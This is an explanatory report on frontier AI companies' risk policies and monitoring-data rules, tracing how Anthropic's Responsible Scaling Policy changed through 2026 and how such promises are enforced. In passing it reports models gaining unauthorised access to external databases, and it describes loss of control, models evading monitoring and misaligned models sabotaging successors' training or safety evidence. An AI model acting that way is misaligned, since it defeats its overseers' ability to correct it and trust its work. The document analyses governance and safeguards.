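# What frontier AI companies promise in their risk policies and monitoring-data rules, and how the promises are enforced

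## What a risk policy is and what can make it binding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A few companies train such models, at great expense, and people use them to write software, answer biology questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone do serious damage. A risk policy is a document that sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

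Risk policies deal mostly with harm on a very large scale, not everyday faults such as wrong or offensive answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. METR found that three dangers appear most often across the policies. A model might help people without specialist training make a biological weapon (many policies add chemical weapons). It might find and exploit weaknesses in software, letting attackers do more damage with fewer skilled people. Or it might do AI research so well that its successors are developed faster than anyone can test them. Several policies add loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot easily stop it. The companies' measures against this last danger are weak so far. Stelling, Murray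 and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

### The if-then form

Most of these documents centre on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will do Y before Z. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for protection. Y is a set of safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run it without the company's restrictions). Z is the step the company delays until Y is ready, which may be public release, further training, or internal deployment (use of the model inside the company). The choice of Z matters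 because a promise about release alone leaves the company free to build the model and use it internally. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A model reaches his threshold when it can advise a would-be attacker interactively, well enough to give the attacker a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development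 when the warning signs appear.

Someone then has to determine whether a model has reached the threshold. The decisive experiment, which nobody can run, would give ordinary people some money, some months and the model, and count how many of them produced a weapon. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen or, most often when Karnofsky wrote, written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to be near the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once tests indicate that a model is fairly close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

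The idea dates from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. A week later, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general proposal with five parts: the limits beyond which scaling becomes unsafe, the protections needed, the tests, the response if protections are not ready, and accountability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies of their own by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. At that summit, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks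 and apply the necessary safeguards.

People could accept this kind of policy while disagreeing about the danger, which was part of its appeal. Someone who expected dangerous models soon would also expect safeguards soon, while someone who thought such models were remote would expect to pay for little more than some tests. But METR, which invented the form, wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary promises to fall short and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It had edited that passage after readers worried about giving the opposite impression.

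### Why records belong to the subject

Many of the promised safeguards depend on monitoring. In METR's 2023 example, a developer whose model could increase the risk from biological weapons would need monitoring and restrictions before deploying it. Monitoring uses prompt and output logs, which store what users ask and what the model answers. An AI agent, a model that acts on a computer over many steps, also leaves activity logs of the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. A classifier is a smaller model that scores prompts or outputs for signs of misuse, so the company can block an answer or send the case to a human reviewer. Data retention means keeping any of these records for a set period. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering.

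A classifier can score a prompt as it arrives without anyone storing the text, but investigating past use requires records. Someone who wants help with a weapon may spread the work over forty harmless-looking questions, several accounts and a few weeks, so that the pattern shows only in the whole series. Or a company may learn in June of a trick that users have been using since March, and want to know who used it. Companies face the same difficulty with AI agents working internally. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, and an investigator without activity logs would have little from which to reconstruct such an episode. OpenAI's policy warns that if models that combine hacking skill with long independent action could get around the company's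 monitoring, OpenAI might lose its ability to track all the other risks.

Records are also needed to check whether a company has kept its promises. If a company promises to watch for misuse but deletes its logs after a month, an auditor who arrives in the spring can learn nothing about the previous autumn. The policies can give little detail about these records. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's policy and found that the earlier one listed what monitoring after release would draw on, including incidents of misuse and statistics about the monitoring itself, while the later one kept only the general phrase "post-market monitoring". Keeping logs longer also has risks, because they hold medical questions, source code and trade secrets that could be stolen. A developer's promise to detect misuse can therefore conflict with a customer's wish for privacy.

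### An invented promise

Four questions help to establish what a promise is worth. What exactly did the company promise, and about which models? What records exist to show whether it kept its promise? Who outside the company can check? What happens if the company breaks the promise? A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. For example, a company may make a precise promise and keep complete logs but not let any outsider inspect them.

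Here is an invented promise of a familiar kind: "If a model can significantly assist in making biological weapons, we will apply sufficient safeguards before releasing it. We may revise this policy as the science develops." A company could follow this promise exactly and still release almost any model, even though the promise sounds firm and specifies a capability, a response and a deadline.

The phrase "significantly assist" doesn't specify who is being assisted or what the assistance is compared with. A trained microbiologist and a student with a search engine need quite different help. Karnofsky offers a more precise trigger, in which the attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise, and a "substantial" chance of success means, for instance, more than 10%. These numbers are debatable and would be difficult to measure, but two people looking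 at the same results would at least be arguing about the same thing. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining the risk they will tolerate in terms that an outsider could verify.

The invented text doesn't specify who judges what is "sufficient". Usually management decides. OpenAI's real standard is similar. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation of an internal advisory group. Some discretion is hard to avoid while there is no settled measure of how well a safeguard must hold, but the people who exercise it know the consequences of a refusal. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the heavy consequences of a pause create strong incentives for superficial compliance.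 The same pressure affects decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has itself argued that burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that one had.

The right to revise turns the promise into a statement of present intentions. A company with a model over the threshold and no safeguards ready can raise the threshold and then release the model without breaking its policy. METR found an update clause in all twelve policies. Such clauses are reasonable because the tests are new and a safeguard promised in 2023 may be the wrong one in 2026. But outsiders need notice and an explanation of changes, and they do not always get them. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened commitments without clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to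 pause and explained why at length. The explanation was more honest and gave critics something to answer, but it did not keep the commitment in place.

Under some policies, the developer may relax its safeguards without revising the policy if a competitor is pressing ahead without equivalent ones. METR and Karnofsky both recommended such clauses. They reasoned that if only the careful companies paused, frontier development could be left to careless ones. METR's condition was that a developer using the clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

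The invented promise also gives outsiders no right to see the test results, the safeguards or the logs. Anyone who suspected a breach would have to argue from the company's own summary, so even a perfectly precise trigger would be of limited use. Real policies do little better. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a zero on whether they commit to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

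A stricter policy would not be difficult to write. The company would name the test and the score that counts, release the model only after an outside team had tried and failed to break the safeguards, give ninety days' notice of any revision, and let the team publish its findings. But such a policy would be rigid. If the test were badly designed, the company would have to hold back a harmless model, and METR worried from the beginning about evaluations that constantly raise false alarms. Still, most companies could tighten their policies a fair amount before rigidity became a serious problem. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, against a median of 18%.

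### Who can hold a company to its word

Clearer wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but for a promise to bind, someone must also be able to impose consequences for a breach. That person or body may be part of the company, review it from outside, have a contract with it, or enforce a law against it.

Every policy relies on the company's own governance. At OpenAI, a board committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. Most companies describe less than this. When Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' documents, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored nothing for internal audit. Because the ratings cover only documents, a company may have better or worse controls than it publishes.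 Either way, these controls work only as long as directors and senior staff are willing to impose a loss on their own firm.

Outside reviewers have less to lose than insiders, but the company generally decides what they may examine. In the version of its policy in force during 2025, Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That mandate would let a reviewer check whether the company had written the required reports, but not whether they were right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

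The public generally can't enforce a policy on a website as a contract, because it has made no agreement with the company. Contracts still matter in two narrower ways. Employment agreements can silence the people best placed to notice a breach, so Anthropic promised in the same 2025 version not to impose non-disparagement terms that would keep staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Customer agreements govern records, and where one requires zero data retention (ZDR), the provider may be more firmly bound to discard a prompt than to search it for misuse.

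A law can make a voluntary policy binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a similar document. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the claims. But developers still write the frameworks they must follow, so a developer can respond to the legal requirement with a separate, less detailed framework and keep its detailed promises in its voluntary policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,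 accuses Anthropic of doing this.

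## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's risk policy has the longest history of any, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. At first the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Now it mainly promises to publish a report every few months on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Most of that change came in a February 2026 rewrite, though Anthropic had been loosening parts of the original policy since 2024.

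### AI Safety Levels and the pause

Versions 1 and 2 used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered scale with stricter protections for more dangerous models. In version 1, a level referred to both a class of models and the protections for it. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it referred only to the protections, and separate capability thresholds determined which ones a model needed. ASL-3 had a Deployment Standard to guard against misuse by users and a Security Standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's log of policy changes still includes its 2024 plans for the Deployment Standard (Anthropic, 2026). The company would control who had access, use classifiers to score prompts and answers in real time, have slower, stronger models examine suspicious material afterwards, and patch any newly found jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions).

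The promise to pause followed from the ASL system. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, contains a plainer public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Both wordings cover training, so the promise was not limited to release.

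The definition of falling behind became less definite over time. Version 1 relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. Version 2.0 required the company to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The commitment itself stayed, as Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stressed. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. The company explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in groups that neatly match the levels.

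A change Anthropic made in a footnote on 14 May 2025 had a more concrete effect. Until then, the ASL-3 Security Standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from the attackers it had to protect against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak would bring about more easily than a theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model anyway. This is a plausible argument about the likeliest route to harm, but the change also made ASL-3 easier to meet just before a release that depended on it, and outsiders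 could not tell whether that was the motive.

### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the required "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that a model that passed could be scaled up considerably before reaching the threshold.

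Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing techniques are more serious, because a model tested without them may look weaker than it is. For three of the lapses, part of the remedy was to change the rule: Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months, clarified the ambiguous passage and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It had a decent argument for the longer interval, since teams had been forced to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Anthropic also concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better.

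Outsiders could not have discovered any of this without being told. Even people inside the company could identify the lateness and the missing buffer as lapses only because version 1 contained numbers, and later versions contain fewer of them.

### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply its thresholds. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

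Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change with the worry that if one developer paused alone, careless developers would be left at the frontier. The same worry had led METR and Karnofsky to recommend exceptions for competition. Anthropic adds that a careful company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

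Anthropic therefore divided its measures into company plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and industry-wide recommendations, which describe what all frontier developers would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They now include the old duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. The company had amended the new policy four times by 8 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

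### Four thresholds

Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic already treats its most powerful models as having this ability, and promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously, but does not guarantee that it will do so against attackers who keep adapting.

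The higher weapons threshold concerns new kinds of weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. Before May 2026, the model only had to help significantly, but the damage had to go far beyond COVID-19. For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to share proposals for early detection with policymakers. It does not say here that it expects to meet its own recommendation. ASL-3 security does not cover sophisticated insiders, so the plan could fall well short of the recommendation.

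A further threshold covers misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies once people rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. These conditions are most likely to arise inside an AI company, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic plans to describe the models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. The plan includes only this reporting, though Anthropic also expects to meet the corresponding recommendation.

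The threshold for automated research matters most to the rest of the policy, because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" and triggers further duties. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

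Anthropic has defined this threshold three times in under five months. Version 3.0 used AI progress between 2018 and 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared the rate of progress with the rate expected without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds a second comparison, with the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Suppose a chip shortage would halve the rate of progress without AI's help, but AI tools doubled it back to its old level. That could count as a doubling under version 3.1, but it would not under version 3.4, because progress would be no faster than before.

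Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect the runaway acceleration it wants to detect, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The choice of measure mattered in practice by November 2026, when Anthropic made a determination on this threshold and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

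### Duties, expectations and aspirations

The clauses of version 3.4 vary considerably in strength. When Anthropic writes "we will" and names a specific act, someone who knows the facts could recognise a breach. When it writes "we expect", it is making a forecast, which can turn out wrong without Anthropic breaking a promise. Other clauses describe only what Anthropic hopes or tries to do.

| Strength | Subject | Operative words |
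|---|---|---|
| Firm duty | ASL-3 protections | "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" |
| Firm duty | Risk Reports | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" |
| Firm duty | Redactions | "We will disclose the existence of each redaction" |
| Firm duty with an alternative | Safeguards described in a Risk Report | "keep our future practices in line with this description or track and report" |
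| Conditional duty | Delay, depending on competitors | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Expectation | Industry-wide standard on known weapons | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" |
| Expectation | Safety once research is automated | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" |
| Aspiration | Industry-wide recommendations | "We aspire to advance the latter" |
| Aspiration | Roadmap goals | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
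| Aspiration | Regular outside review | "We will work toward a practice of seeking" |

Most of the firm duties are about publishing and sharing documents. The ASL-3 protections are the main exception, and a valuable one. For other safeguards, the policy has changed so much that Anthropic can weaken one it described in a Risk Report and still comply if it tracks the change and reports it, generally in the next Risk Report. The policy adds only that the company "should make a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

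Anthropic can also change the firm duties. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose amendments, and the board approves them. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### What remains of the pause

An appendix to the policy keeps a conditional version of the pause, only for models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort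 to adopt any markedly better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a cost Anthropic could match, though it won't necessarily delay development or deployment to do so.

If three companies are close together and one has weak safeguards, or publishes too little for anyone to judge them, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and lacks strong evidence about everyone. This situation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, so the gap follows from its argument. The gap is wider than some press coverage suggested. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, but under the appendix it is enough that a competitor may soon develop one.

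Restricting the duties to highly capable models leaves another gap. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate research would trigger neither duty, however far ahead Anthropic was. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and has made clear since version 3.1 that it is free to do so, but this gives nobody grounds to demand a pause.

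### Risk Reports

Because the pause now applies only in these cases, the policy relies heavily on the Risk Reports. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

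For each threat, Anthropic must set out its evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own industry-wide recommendations. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk, and review what has changed since the last report, including safeguards it altered and Roadmap goals it missed. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models contribute as much. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, the section on misalignment alone sets out its argument in eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That section also includes a list of limitations, an appendix on internal monitoring and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

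Three to six months is a long time in this industry, so the policy provides for updates in between. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed for risk. For a significantly riskier internal model, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier. That determination may come well after staff start using the model, so the public may learn of the risk when internal use is already under way.

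Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board's members. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only if a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. In that case, if Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The extra check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that others would go ahead anyway.

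### When an outsider must look

Outside review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that the public version omits something important to the overall level of risk, so its readers could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is.

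A lightly redacted report on a highly capable model therefore needs no reviewer. This is somewhat reasonable, since anyone can review a nearly complete public report. A heavily redacted report on a model below the threshold needs no reviewer either, which is harder to defend because that report could concern biological weapons. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a public or private external review of all or part of any Risk Report. Anthropic must then carry out the review.

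The rules for the review are fairly strong. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties there, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the reasoning, state their disagreements and comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable. Apart from confidential details, they may publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a zero on this point in 2025, so this is an improvement on paper.

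But Anthropic can go ahead without waiting for the review. Reviewers receive the report within a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days of that. By then the chief executive and the RSO have already made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing external review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and may require this later.

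### The board, the Trust and the staff

The Trust gained most of its powers over Risk Reports in 2026, but it cannot veto changes to the policy. The board only has to consult the Trust. The board could therefore remove the Trust's right to request a review even if the Trust objected, though the board would have to publish the change.

At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic restricted access because that group was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. The rest of the group now gets a version with minimal redactions. An employee who suspects a breach can report it, openly or anonymously, to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the employee from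 retaliation and update the board quarterly on all such complaints. In March 2026 it published an expanded procedure, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may provide public notice". Because public notice is optional, such a breach could remain unknown outside the company under the policy alone. The policy also requires proportionate corrective action but doesn't specify any penalty.

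Version 3.4 also keeps the roughly annual third-party review, with the same narrow mandate as in 2025. The clause does not require Anthropic to publish the result. Anthropic's log of policy updates covers new versions, the 2024 lapses and the new complaints procedure, but as of its 26 May 2026 update it listed no third-party procedural review. One may have taken place without being published.

### A Roadmap goal from target to grade

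The Frontier Safety Roadmap in version 3 is a public list of goals with dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Anthropic hopes that announcing the goals will push its departments to cooperate on work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. It promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company cannot achieve it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company aimed to choose and begin between one and three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April 2026. These were unusually ambitious research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers. By 2 April, Anthropic had begun two. One was a small prototype of an AI laboratory under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The other, provable inference, was a way of signing a model's outputs so that Anthropic could confirm which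 weights had produced them, and so detect a model that someone had secretly altered.

Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines for the secure laboratory by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September. It had shifted the resources to more ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more good. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

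On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its Roadmap page that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the laboratory project. It had built prototype environments, completed the inventory and begun putting the controls into production, but had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. It also judged the signing project a success. The prototype ran on real traffic, and the signing system introduced during the project had caught one harmless fault.

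Anthropic disclosed the postponement, its reason and the missing physical controls in its log, which is more than most companies offer. But Anthropic alone decided that physical controls were not among the substantive components, and the public cannot see the inventory or the prototypes. Another of its goals is easier to assess because it has a numerical result. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. In 24 tests, each pairing a question with a version of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. Here too the company ran the comparison itself, and as of October it had not published the details.

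Anthropic retired a goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution 18 days after the target date. The constitution is the public document describing how the models should behave. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It decided not to set a follow-up goal on data retention. A goal for comprehensive internal logging runs until January 2027.

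### The dispute over dropping the pause

Many readers of version 3.0 concluded that Anthropic had broken its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked the company for openly announcing that it would not keep them, but said that people had relied on them and that breaking them made future trust harder, both among laboratories and between laboratories and governments. In a second post, he described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

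Holden Karnofsky, whose work on if-then commitments is discussed above, led the development of version 3 at Anthropic and had argued for the change for about a year. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that many people still read the old policy as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the company didn't feel unilateral commitments made sense with rivals "blazing ahead".

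Anthropic had the right to revise its policy, so it broke no rule of its own, but that does not resolve the complaint that people had relied on the pause. Karnofsky's claim that the old commitments were a mistake is stronger. If Anthropic would not have stopped while its competitors continued, then people who trusted the pause were already misinformed, and Anthropic corrected that with version 3.0.

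Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, take a similar position. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency but note that both still rely largely on self-reporting. Their main worry is that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They write that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

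The argument was still going in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitment among several reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic was. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

Anthropic then announced a delay that its published policy did not clearly require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and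 that it had freed staff to help find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and said that the company might lengthen its own waiting period.

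## Anthropic's AI research threshold and METR's outside review

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's remaining duties to delay depend on this threshold, as does its requirement for outside review of some heavily redacted Risk Reports. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the policy lets Anthropic count expected progress.

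### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic reaches the threshold if a model could replace all its researchers or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic judged in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The dispute is therefore about whether automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

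In the policy's example, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold in a normal year. A year at double speed fits in two normal years of growth, which multiply to 81-fold. For other speeds, the yearly growth is 9 raised to the power of the speed-up, so progress at 1.5 times the normal rate gives 27-fold growth and 1.9 times gives about 65-fold.

The result depends heavily on what counts as normal. In an earlier version of the policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic multiplied yearly gains of 4.2 times in computing power, 2.8 times in algorithms and 3 times in improvements after training to get a baseline of about 35 times a year, and so about 1,000 times for a year of doubled progress. The figure of 3 was an informal estimate. If it had been 2, the baseline would have been about 24 and the doubled figure about 550. The current version instead refers to progress in "aggregate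 capabilities", which avoids those uncertain inputs but doesn't specify how to measure them.

Version 3.4 requires a doubling relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best rate it saw without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must look likely to bring more acceleration if it continues. Anthropic may rely on either an observed or an expected doubling.

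### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, and rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this conclusion noticeably less confident than before, and points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. A test saturates when models score so well that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic could no longer get much reassurance from tasks its models failed, so it relied more on its estimate of the pace of research.

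Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but "by less than a factor of 2", according to the public report. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, though it thought its models had done much to sustain the faster trend since.

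"Less than a factor of 2" could mean 1.2, which is some way below the threshold, or 1.99, where an ordinary measurement error could hide that Anthropic had crossed it. Readers of the public report could not tell which was closer to the actual figure.

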